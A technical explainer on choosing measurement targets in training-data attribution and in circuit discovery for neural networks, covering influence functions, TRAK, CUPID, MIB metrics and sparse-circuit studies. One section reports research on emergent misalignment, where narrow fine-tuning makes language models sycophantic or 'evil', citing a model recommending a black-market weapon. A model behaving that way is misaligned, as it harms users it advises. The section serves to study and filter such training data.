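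The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that its Hessian $H$ is invertible. Neural network losses don't have a single minimum, and $H$ is hard to invert because it has a row and a column for every parameter. In practice, researchers replace $H$ with an approximation that is always invertible.

### Choosing the measurement function

The measurement can be almost any number computed from the model, but the formula needs its gradient.

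| Measurement | Does it need the right answer? | Is there a usable gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of an answer | Only to choose which answer | Yes |
| Loss on a test example | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of a given completion | No | Yes |
| Accuracy on a test set | Yes | No |
| Reward | It needs a rule or a judge that scores outcomes | Not directly, but trials can supply an estimate |

Accuracy has no usable gradient because a tiny change in the parameters almost never changes which answer the model ranks first. To study accuracy, an analyst has to compute scores for something smoother, such as loss, and then check the effect on accuracy by retraining. The probability of a completion is an output even when the completion is false, so an analyst can use it to investigate which documents made a model likely to repeat a false claim.

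The first two rows are close relatives. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, its log-odds are

$$m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Solving for $p$ gives $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$, so the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p=\log(1+e^{-m})$. Its derivative is

$$\frac{d(-\log p)}{dm}=-\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}=-(1-p)$$

By the chain rule, the influence of any training example on the loss is its influence on the log-odds multiplied by $-(1-p)$:

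$$I_{\text{loss}}(z)=-(1-p)\,I_m(z)$$

For a single query, $1-p$ is one fixed number. Both measurements therefore put the training examples in the same order, apart from the reversed sign, and the example that raises the log-odds most is also the one that lowers the loss most. The question of what shaped the right answer's score and the question of what improved the prediction have the same answer here. (They come apart if the analyst measures the log-odds of a wrong answer, such as "Wolf" for the husky.)

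Over many queries the two rankings can differ, because $p$ varies between queries and loss gives more weight to those where $p$ is low. Suppose training example A raises $m$ by 1.0 on a query where $p=0.99$, B raises $m$ by 0.1 on a query where $p=0.5$, and neither affects the other's query.

| Total over both queries | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in log-odds | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| First-order reduction in loss | 0.01 | 0.05 |
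| First-order increase in probability | 0.01 | 0.025 |

A scores ten times higher than B on summed log-odds, but B scores five times higher than A on reduction in loss. The factor of five is a first-order estimate, which uses only the slope at the starting point. The exact reductions in loss, 0.006 for A and 0.049 for B, give the same ranking. A raised the model's confidence where it was already high. In a problem with two classes, B might also change the accuracy, because it moves the model from even odds towards the right answer.

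A single passage of text counts as many queries, because a language model's loss on the passage is a sum over its tokens. Measuring the loss gives most weight to the tokens that the model predicted badly, whereas summing the log-odds counts every token's change equally, including changes to tokens that were never in doubt.

The same factor also applies to training examples. The loss on $z$ has the gradient $-(1-p_z)\nabla m_z$, where $p_z$ and $m_z$ are the probability and log-odds of its own label, so

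$$I_m(z)=\frac{1-p_z}{N}\,\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla m_z$$

Examples that the model already fits with near certainty tend to get small scores whichever measurement is used, because their gradients are now close to zero.

### Which measurements can be predicted well

Researchers also choose a measurement because their methods can predict it accurately. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used test of this accuracy, the *linear datamodeling score*, in *TRAK*. They retrained models on 100 random halves of a training set and recorded the measurement for each query. For each half, they predicted the measurement by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded values, averaged over queries.

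For a single query, this test hardly distinguishes between log-odds and loss. Loss always falls as log-odds rise, so switching from one to the other reverses the order of both the predictions and the results. Yet Park and colleagues argued firmly for log-odds and wrote that loss does not work well, because TRAK relies on a linear approximation. It approximates the measurement as a linear function of the parameters, which turns the training of a neural network into a logistic regression, a problem with a well-established formula for the effect of leaving out one example. The choice of measurement therefore determines which part of the model TRAK treats as linear. Log-odds are close enough to linear for this purpose, but loss is a sharply curved function of the log-odds. Park and colleagues preferred log-odds for the quality of the approximation, so their preference does not bear on whether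 to explain outputs or performance.

With 20 trained models, TRAK scored 0.27 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while an earlier implementation of influence functions scored 0.04. Wang and colleagues later kept TRAK's log-odds for classifiers, with the sign reversed, and used absolute error for regression and training loss for the language model GPT-2, all of which depend on the right answer. They calculated $H^{-1}\nabla f$ more accurately by using a fast approximation of the Hessian to speed up a slower, more exact method. On CIFAR-10, the average of several models' scores then reached a correlation of about 0.6, compared with 0.25 for the fast approximation alone. The measurement was the same in both cases, so much of the earlier inaccuracy came from the Hessian approximation.

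Ilyas and Engstrom calculated the exact derivative of the test loss through the entire training run. When they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, their predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a small Google language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing. Removing 1% of the data is an easier test than removing half, but loss is evidently a workable measurement when the derivative is exact and the change is small. The method needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to the weights, so standard procedures often have to be modified.

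An accurate measure of which training examples influenced an answer may not pick out the examples that state it. Park and colleagues applied TRAK to a language model with 300 million parameters that had learnt facts from a set of short abstracts. A keyword search was much better than TRAK at finding abstracts that stated a given fact. But when they removed the abstracts that TRAK ranked highest and trained the model again, its accuracy on those facts fell by 34%. Removing the keyword search's choices lowered accuracy by 10%, and removing the abstracts that stated the facts lowered it by only 12%. The model may have combined several facts or learnt from sentence patterns. For example, an abstract saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it work out that a person from Korea is Korean.

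Choosing what to measure is harder for image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. If someone suspects that a generated image copies protected works, the natural measurement is the probability of generating that image. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, explain that this probability is hard to compute and differentiate. They tried substitutes, including a standard lower bound on its logarithm and the training loss on the generated image, which measures how well the model predicts noise added to that image. The training loss works as an output measurement here because it stands in for the probability of an image the model itself produced.

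Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that they could better predict how the lower bound would change after retraining by putting the gradient of the training loss into the formula instead of the gradient of the bound itself. The same was true of the log-probability. The loss and the bound both add up errors from different noise levels, but weight them differently, and errors at noisier levels were often good substitutes for errors at less noisy ones. They don't have a full explanation. Their influence functions also predicted too often that removing data would reduce the loss on a generated image, when in practice removal mostly increased it.

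Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that with large enough training sets, the log-probability of a generated image hardly changed whichever half of the data they removed. Even a perfect attribution method would find little effect in that case, because no particular half was necessary. Removing the images picked out by the scores did raise the loss more than removing those chosen by competing methods, so the scores are useful for exploring a model. The researchers think that copyright disputes, where the size of the predicted change matters, need better methods.

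### Examples that change the spread of outcomes

Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Measurements therefore vary from one training run to another. The linear datamodeling score averages over those runs, while Ilyas and Engstrom fix the random choices and ask how one particular model would have turned out if its training data had been different.

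An average can miss an important effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the whole distribution of the measurement with and without a training example. The comparison can use the mean, the variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

The difference appears in a small regression problem with one input variable. Removing the training point $x_{30}$ changed the average prediction at a chosen test input the most. Removing $x_{31}$ changed the average only modestly, but the retrained models' predictions then varied far more. A ranking by change in average prediction would put $x_{30}$ first, while the Wasserstein distance put $x_{31}$ first. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, the method found examples whose removal would reduce the variance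 while barely affecting the mean, and retraining confirmed this.

Output and loss part ways here too. If $g$ is the prediction of a randomly trained model and $y$ is the right answer, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-y)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[g]-y\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(g)$$

A training example that makes a model's predictions less variable without changing their average lowers the average loss. Measuring the example's influence on the average output would miss this improvement, so someone who wants to know why a model is reliable should measure the loss or the variance directly.

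### When success depends on a sequence of actions

The difference between shaping a model's output and improving its performance is especially clear in robots that learn by imitation. Engineers train a *policy*, a model that chooses actions, to copy human demonstrations, then judge it by whether it completes the task. Some demonstrations may harm the policy even if all of them are successful. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) defines separate measures of a demonstration's influence on actions and on performance. *Action influence* is a demonstration's effect on the log-probability of an action that the robot took. It identifies which demonstrations made the robot act as it did, whether or not the action was wise. *Performance influence* is a demonstration's effect on the policy's expected return, where a successful trial counts as $+1$ and a failed one as $-1$.

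Nobody can differentiate the expected return directly, because it depends on how the physical world responds. Agia and colleagues get round this with a standard result from reinforcement learning. The probability of a whole trial $\tau$ is a product of two kinds of term, the policy's probabilities for its actions and the world's probabilities for what happens next. Only the policy's terms depend on the parameters. If $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R(\tau)$ is the return, the gradient of the expected return $J_\pi$ is

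$$\nabla J_\pi=\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

Putting this into the influence formula in place of $\nabla f$ gives the performance influence of a demonstration $\xi$:

$$I_{J_\pi}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}I_{\log\pi(a\mid s)}(\xi)\Big]$$

Performance influence is therefore action influence multiplied by +1 for trials that succeeded and −1 for trials that failed. To estimate it, an engineer runs the robot several times, computes the action influences for each trial, and averages the signed values.

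In simulated tasks, Agia and colleagues compared their method, CUPID, with one that selects demonstrations for quality. The quality method chose demonstrations that humans had rated more highly, yet policies trained on CUPID's choices succeeded at least as often. On a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, the original policy succeeded in 44% of trials. It had learnt to associate a white background with a horizontal pull, and pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top and would fall. After CUPID removed the demonstrations responsible, the policy succeeded in 84% of trials.

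In another task, the robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and the rest showed it being picked up and placed. Agia and colleagues then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. Training on the demonstrations CUPID selected raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%.

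This result, though impressive, is weaker evidence for performance influence than it appears. If a policy fails every time, its expected return is $-1$ and a very small change to the parameters leaves it there, so the exact performance influence of every demonstration is zero. The estimate from a limited number of trials is not zero, however. Because every return is $-1$, the estimate is action influence with the sign reversed. The engineers in effect removed the demonstrations that had most encouraged the failing behaviour, and they could have got the same ranking from output attribution once they knew the behaviour had failed. The bookshelf task, which had both successes and failures, is a better test of weighting by return.

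The real-robot results also rest on only 25 evaluation trials per policy, and the scores become noisy when they are estimated from few trials. CUPID ranks demonstrations one at a time, so it does not account for how two of them might duplicate or complement each other.

### Measuring a concept inside the model

Some behaviours don't correspond to any single answer. A model can flatter its users in thousands of different sentences, and the loss on one flattering reply also depends on that reply's topic and wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on a sample response with a measurement taken inside the model. They choose a direction $v$ in the space of a layer's *activations*, the numbers that the layer computes for a given input, so that movement along $v$ corresponds to a concept such as "evil". If $a(x;\theta)$ stands for the activations on a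 test input $x$, the measurement is

$$f_v(\theta)=v^\top a(x;\theta)$$

The rest of the influence formula is unchanged. Because $f_v$ does not include the correct answer, Concept Influence is closest to an output attribution, though it measures an intermediate state instead of the final output.

Kowal and colleagues tested it on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a language model behave badly on unrelated questions. They used four datasets, containing insecure code, bad medical advice, objectionable opinions and wrong solutions to math problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ranked the training examples by influence, and then retrained with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked examples removed. Another language model rated the results for evil and for sycophancy on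 a scale from 0 to 100.

Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on all of them. For the insecure code dataset, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full set and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

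Changing the measurement also changed the rankings. Scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets, although the two methods differ only in $\nabla f$. In one case, the fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, with asides about identity checks and privacy law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by topic and looked for the most influential groups. Ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and cooking highest, while Concept Influence ranked historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime highest. They also report that the top group's score was nearly 2,000 times higher under Concept Influence, but that ratio means little because one score is a change in loss and the other is a change in activation.

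Concept Influence is no faster than an ordinary influence function. The large speedups come from two simpler methods, which Kowal and colleagues derive from it by dropping terms. If one replaces $H$ with the identity matrix and ignores how the parameters link one input's activations to another's, only the match between $v$ and the loss gradient at that layer remains. *Projection difference* approximates this match by comparing activations on the training answer $y$ with activations on the answer $y'$ that the model would have given anyway. *Vector filter* omits the comparison with $y'$.

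| Method | What it computes for a training example | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the loss of a sample response | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Effect on activation along $v$ | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | $v^\top[a(x,y)-a(x,y')]$ | 142 |
| Vector filter | $v^\top a(x,y)$ | 57 |

The times for the first two methods exclude approximating $H^{-1}$. Vector filter is about 20 times faster, but it only checks whether a training example contains the concept and doesn't estimate what training on it would do. It worked well when the training data resembled the test questions. It sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples in the mistaken mathematics, where nothing looks evil on the surface.

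The vector filter, which takes little compute, was good enough on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations of which 2–3% are toxic. The model's score for following instructions rose from 38 to 67, and its evil score rose from 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter ranked safest, the model again scored 67 for instructions, with an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when they kept more than 10% of the data, and slightly worse, though within the margin of error, when they kept very little. The evil scores are all close to zero on a scale of 100, so this experiment distinguishes the methods less clearly than the experiments on deliberately harmful datasets did.

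Concept Influence uses a target that doesn't depend on one reply's exact words, but the analyst must know which concept to look for and have a direction that represents it faithfully. If $v$ actually tracks violent vocabulary, the method will find training examples that promote that vocabulary. The formula also holds $v$ fixed, although fine-tuning might change how the model represents the concept. A model may also represent evil strongly while refusing to help with it, so an active concept doesn't imply a harmful answer. Retraining the model and rating its new answers, as Kowal and colleagues did, connects the internal measurement to behaviour.

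## Circuits: good performance or a close match to the model

Some researchers want to know which parts of a network let it succeed at a task, so they look for a circuit that performs the task well by itself. Others want to know how the network behaves on the task, including its mistakes, so they look for a circuit that does whatever the full model does. The two standards can favour different circuits, because a circuit that leaves out components that make the right answer less likely can outperform the full model.

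### Finding a circuit step by step

Most research on circuits is about *transformers*, the networks behind language models. Their layers contain *attention heads*, which move information between tokens, and *MLPs*, which process each token separately. Each component can use the output of every earlier component, so researchers represent a transformer as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in many of these studies, has 144 heads, 12 MLPs and about 32,000 edges.

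Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the workflow that earlier researchers had followed by hand. A typical automated search now goes like this:

1. Choose a task and collect prompts for it. In *indirect object identification* (IOI), the most common test task, a prompt might be "When Anna and Tom got home, Tom handed the keys to", and the right answer is "Anna".
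2. Pair each prompt with a *counterfactual*, a similar prompt that lacks the information needed for the answer. Changing the second "Tom" to "Luke" makes it unclear who received the keys.
3. Score each edge by how much a target quantity, such as the logit difference between "Anna" and "Tom", changes when that edge carries its value from the counterfactual.
4. Keep the edges with the highest scores as the circuit.
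5. Run the model on the original prompts with every other edge ablated, usually by giving it its value from the counterfactual.
6. Measure the output.

The counterfactual narrows the question to which name the model produces. Both prompts call for a name, so components that make the model produce a name, but don't affect which one, do the same thing in both and score close to zero.

Exact scores require a separate run of the model for every edge. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all of them at once from gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

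$$(a_u-a'_u)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

where $a_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $a'_u$ is its output on the counterfactual, $a_v$ is the input to $v$, and $m$ is the target quantity. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

The target quantity $m$ also affects the later steps. Keeping the edges with the highest signed scores selects those that raise $m$, while ranking edges by the absolute value of their scores also selects those that lower it. The final measurement can use $m$ again or a different quantity.

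A study may use different targets at different steps. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to prune GPT-2 small. For most tasks, Khadka first ranked the edges by their effect on the logit difference and kept the top 3,000. Khadka then rewarded the agent for removing edges while keeping the KL divergence from the full model low.

Khadka also tested whether ranking edges by KL divergence from the start would have been better, by counting how many edges a circuit needed to close 90% of the gap in KL divergence between an empty circuit and the full model. For five of the ten tasks, both rankings needed the same number. On IOI, the logit-difference ranking needed 1,000 edges and the KL ranking 1,500. On the task of naming a country's capital, only the KL ranking reached 90%. Ranking by the evaluation metric did not reliably help, and Khadka attributes this to the gradient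 estimates, which only loosely track the true effects of edges.

### Circuit performance and circuit-model distance

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models, pointed out that researchers had used the word *faithfulness* for both goals. They start from a ratio that many studies use:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

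Here $m$ is the average logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. The ratio is 0 if the circuit's average logit difference equals that of the fully ablated model, and 1 if it equals that of the full model.

Since larger circuits usually recover more, Mueller and colleagues evaluate each method over a range of sizes. If $C_k$ is the method's circuit containing a share $k$ of the edges, their two measures are

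$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 \big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Mueller and colleagues estimate both areas from ten circuits, the smallest with 0.1% of the edges and the largest with all of them.

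Suppose one method's circuits have a ratio of 1.3 at every size and another's have a ratio of 0.9. (A real curve can't be constant, because a circuit with every edge has a ratio of exactly 1.)

| Ratio at every size | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

CPR prefers the circuits that beat the model by 30%, and CMD prefers those that fall 10% short. To see when the measures disagree, write $|1-f|$ as $(1-f)+2\max(0,f-1)$ and integrate:

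$$\mathrm{CMD}=1-\mathrm{CPR}+2\int_0^1\max\big(0,\,f(C_k)-1\big)\,dk$$

If no circuit overshoots the model, the last term is zero and the two measures rank methods the same way. Any difference in ranking comes from overshoot, which CPR rewards and CMD penalises.

A CMD of zero also shows only that the circuit matches the model on one number, averaged over prompts. The circuit could still differ from the model on every other word in the vocabulary.

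### What the benchmark found

The table gives CPR first and CMD second for the three task-model combinations on which Mueller and colleagues could run all six methods. The multiple-choice questions are about an object's colour, which is given earlier in the prompt.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.28, 0.72 | 0.27, 0.73 |
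| Exact score for each edge | 2.30, 0.02 | 1.21, 0.49 | 0.85, 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20, 0.03 | 0.26, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 1.85, 0.03 | 1.63, 0.02 | 1.16, 0.08 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 1.82, 0.03 | 1.63, 0.01 | 0.77, 0.05 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.98, 0.03 | 1.17, 0.20 |

The two numbers in a cell can describe different circuits, because Mueller and colleagues selected edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute value for CMD. On IOI with Google's Gemma-2 2B, the input version of EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits separated the two names more than three times as strongly as the full model did. Those circuits must have a CMD of at least 2.20, since CMD can't be smaller than the gap between CPR and 1. When Mueller and colleagues selected edges by the absolute value of the same method's scores, the CMD was only 0.04.

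Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), the learned-mask method, matches the best methods on CMD for IOI, but its CPR is far lower. It learns how likely each edge is to belong to the circuit. Its training penalises both the number of edges and the KL divergence from the full model, so it does not reward dropping an edge merely because the edge hurts performance. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected UGS to do worse on CPR.

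The multiple-choice task doesn't fit this explanation, because the learned mask has the highest CPR there. UGS scores are always positive, so both selection rules pick the same circuits, and the formula above shows that nearly all of the mask's 0.20 CMD comes from overshoot. Training keeps the whole output distribution close to the model's at whatever circuit size the penalty favours, but this may not keep the logit difference close at the ten sizes the benchmark tests.

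Exact scores don't always perform best either. They measure the effect of ablating each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of ablating thousands together. They are also slow to compute, so Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples.

Even the choice of ablation can bring task performance into the search for a circuit. *Optimal ablation* replaces a component's activation with a constant vector chosen to minimise the loss on the task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP did best when it scored edges with counterfactual values, with a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for average values and 0.30 for optimal ones. But the benchmark also evaluates circuits with counterfactual values, which favours methods that search with them. Counterfactual values did worst in a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit. In that model, the chance that EAP ranked a true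 circuit edge above another edge was 0.73 with counterfactual values, 0.78 with averages and 0.77 with optimal values.

CPR and CMD both count circuit size on a linear scale, so half of each score depends on circuits that contain more than half of the edges. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a grammar task. Circuits built from one ranking of components recovered the behaviour even at the smallest sizes. Circuits built from a second ranking recovered nothing until they had about 1% of the components, and then overshot. The second ranking still scored better on both CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and CMD (0.05 to 0.06, where lower is better). When the paper put circuit size on a logarithmic scale and gave no credit for overshoot, the first ranking scored better, by 0.76 to 0.59.

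Another part of the benchmark tests whether a particular place in a model stores a particular concept, such as whether an addition requires carrying a one. Mueller and colleagues copy the activations at that place from one prompt into another and check whether the answer changes as it should if the concept is stored there. They first drop every example in which the model gets either prompt wrong, and Gemma-2 2B answers only 65% of their additions correctly. The findings therefore cover only Gemma's correct additions and can't show whether faulty carrying causes its mistakes. Mueller and colleagues suggest extending the test to failures.

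### Logit difference, KL divergence or task loss

Three targets are common in circuit research, and each can prefer a different circuit. Suppose that for the prompt about the keys, only three next words are possible:

| | "Anna" | "Tom" | "the" | Logit difference | KL divergence from model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.79 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Circuit A | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 1.79 | 0.81 | 2.12 |
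| Circuit B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Circuit C | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 1.52 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

Circuit A matches the model's logit difference exactly, although it nearly always continues with "the". Circuit B has the lowest loss and is much better at the task than the full model. Circuit C has the smallest KL divergence and is the only one that behaves like the model overall, but it is slightly worse at the task. Some studies compute the loss over the two candidate answers alone, which, like the logit difference, leaves out the probability of "the".

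ACDC, an early automated method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, used KL divergence. It works backwards from the output, tries removing one edge at a time, and leaves the edge out if the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

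Conmy and colleagues judged targets by how well ACDC recovered such hand-found circuits, and no target was best on every task. The task's own metric worked well when the task was to predict the next argument name in a Python docstring (the text that documents a function). On IOI, pruning by logit difference did worse than pruning by KL divergence.

More recently, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how repeatable the circuits are in a paper titled *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They used Edge Pruning, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep, and ran it from different random starts with either KL divergence or cross-entropy on the task as the target. Overlap here means the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

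| Task | Target | Average number of edges | Accuracy | Overlap of least similar pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 499 | 96.95% | 34% |
| IOI | Task loss | 320 | 98.65% | 6% |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 3,428 | 88.25% | 34% |
| Docstring | Task loss | 1,749 | 99.75% | 11% |

Circuits pruned to minimize task loss were smaller and more accurate than circuits pruned to match the model's output, but much less similar to one another. Many circuits can give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, but fewer can also reproduce the probabilities that the model gives to every other word. Matching those probabilities requires edges that the task doesn't need.

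### Pruning to a target loss

In a prominent OpenAI study, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) pruned models to a target task loss. They first trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes circuits easier to read. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they learned which nodes to keep and froze the others at their average values over the training data. They looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 0.86.

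These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar loss on the training distribution. The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another identifies its type. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

The target loss of 0.15 doesn't depend on the full model's loss. Reaching it shows that the remaining nodes are enough to do the task when everything else is frozen. It doesn't show that the full model uses those nodes for the task, or that the circuit and the model make the same mistakes.

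Gao and colleagues therefore tested the circuits in other ways. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the intact model severely damaged performance on the task. They also used one circuit to predict errors in a task where the model must close a Python list with one bracket or, if the list is nested, two. The circuit detects open brackets, averages the signal over all the preceding tokens, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. In a long list the average should become too weak, and the unpruned model did fail to close long nested lists properly, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a code comment also caused errors in the sparse model, as predicted from the circuit. These are strong results, because a circuit selected for low loss need not reproduce the model's errors. Gao and colleagues still say that full confidence in their circuits would take a stricter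 test, such as a form of causal scrubbing.

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on small models trained on simple stories and found that pruning to a low loss can produce a circuit for something the model doesn't do. Drori took prompts that should end in "he" or "she" and changed the targets to nonsense, using "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still reached a loss below 0.05 with about 30 nodes. The real pronoun task needed about 10, so a circuit for the nonsense task was only slightly harder to find.

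A second experiment tested circuits on prompts unlike those used for pruning. Each prompt mentions two people and ends with a pronoun for the first, which the model has to predict. In the pruning prompts, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by predicting the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model doesn't use this shortcut, since it was right on 81% of prompts with two people of the same gender. Drori pruned it 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of those circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the genders matched.

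Individual nodes also changed their roles. One node responded positively to male names and hardly at all to female ones in the full model, but in the pruned circuit it responded negatively to female names instead. In another circuit, an attention head that normally focuses on the name spread its attention evenly over the prompt.

A step that rescales activations just before the output is part of the explanation. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so this step magnifies what remains, and a few nodes that barely matter in the full model can determine the output. When Drori held the scale at its original value, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits generalised better in one model and worse in another, so the rescaling wasn't the whole problem.

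Drori replaced removed activations with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which stay closer to the model's normal activations. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but would have needed around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The experiments therefore don't refute the OpenAI circuits, but they show that a small, readable circuit with low loss can misdescribe the model.

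### Many circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues looked for different circuits that do the same job. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name every time, even with all other edges set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Only 11 edges were common to 20 such circuits, which averaged 99.6% accuracy.

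Those 11 edges alone still gave over 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues reduced them further to a chain of three, which runs from the input through the first MLP to one attention head and then to the output. The chain alone chose the right name 86.7% of the time. When they removed any one of its edges from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher, and when they removed any two, it fell to about 31%. If the full model relied on these edges only as a chain, removing one would lower accuracy as much as removing all three. So although the chain can do most of the task, it doesn't describe how the intact model does it.

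Accuracy in these experiments requires only that the right name be more probable than the other one, and many different circuits can meet that standard. Stricter targets reduce this variety but don't eliminate it. ACDC, for example, prunes by KL divergence. When Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it visited attention heads, the resulting circuits averaged 353 edges but had only 174 in common. EAP chose different edges when only the names in the prompts changed.

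Circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models on a task that involves copying a sequence of tokens, with common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare tokens, but edges found with one kind also worked for the other. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

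Chen and colleagues conclude that one model contains many competing mechanisms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues think that discovery methods sample from many equivalent descriptions of a single mechanism. The 11 shared edges that account for most of the performance on IOI are consistent with the second reading. Either way, finding a circuit doesn't show that it is the only one, and two circuits with different edges may compute the same thing.

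Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common evaluation shortcut makes circuits look better than they are. Many studies keep every edge that leaves a selected component, including edges the method rejected. This raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

A close match to the model's outputs doesn't guarantee the right mechanism either. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines cross-layer transcoders, a popular tool for replacing parts of a model with a more readable substitute. In a toy model whose true circuit is known, the substitute could match the model's behaviour while wrongly representing a computation with several successive steps as a sum of single steps.

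### What the intact model relies on

A circuit is *sufficient* if it can do the task when everything else is ablated, and *necessary* if the model fails without it. Neither property alone identifies the circuit that the intact model relies on. For example, if a model has a main route to the right answer and a backup that is inactive unless the main route fails, the backup can be sufficient even though the intact model doesn't use it. The main route is then not necessary, because the backup can replace it.

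| Test | Main route | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only this route | Right answer | Right answer |
| Remove this route | Right answer | Right answer |
| Remove this route and hold the other at its usual activity | Wrong answer | Right answer |

The backup is sufficient on its own, although the intact model never uses it. Removing the main route does not lower performance because the backup takes over. Only the third test, which stops the backup from responding, shows which route produced the answer.

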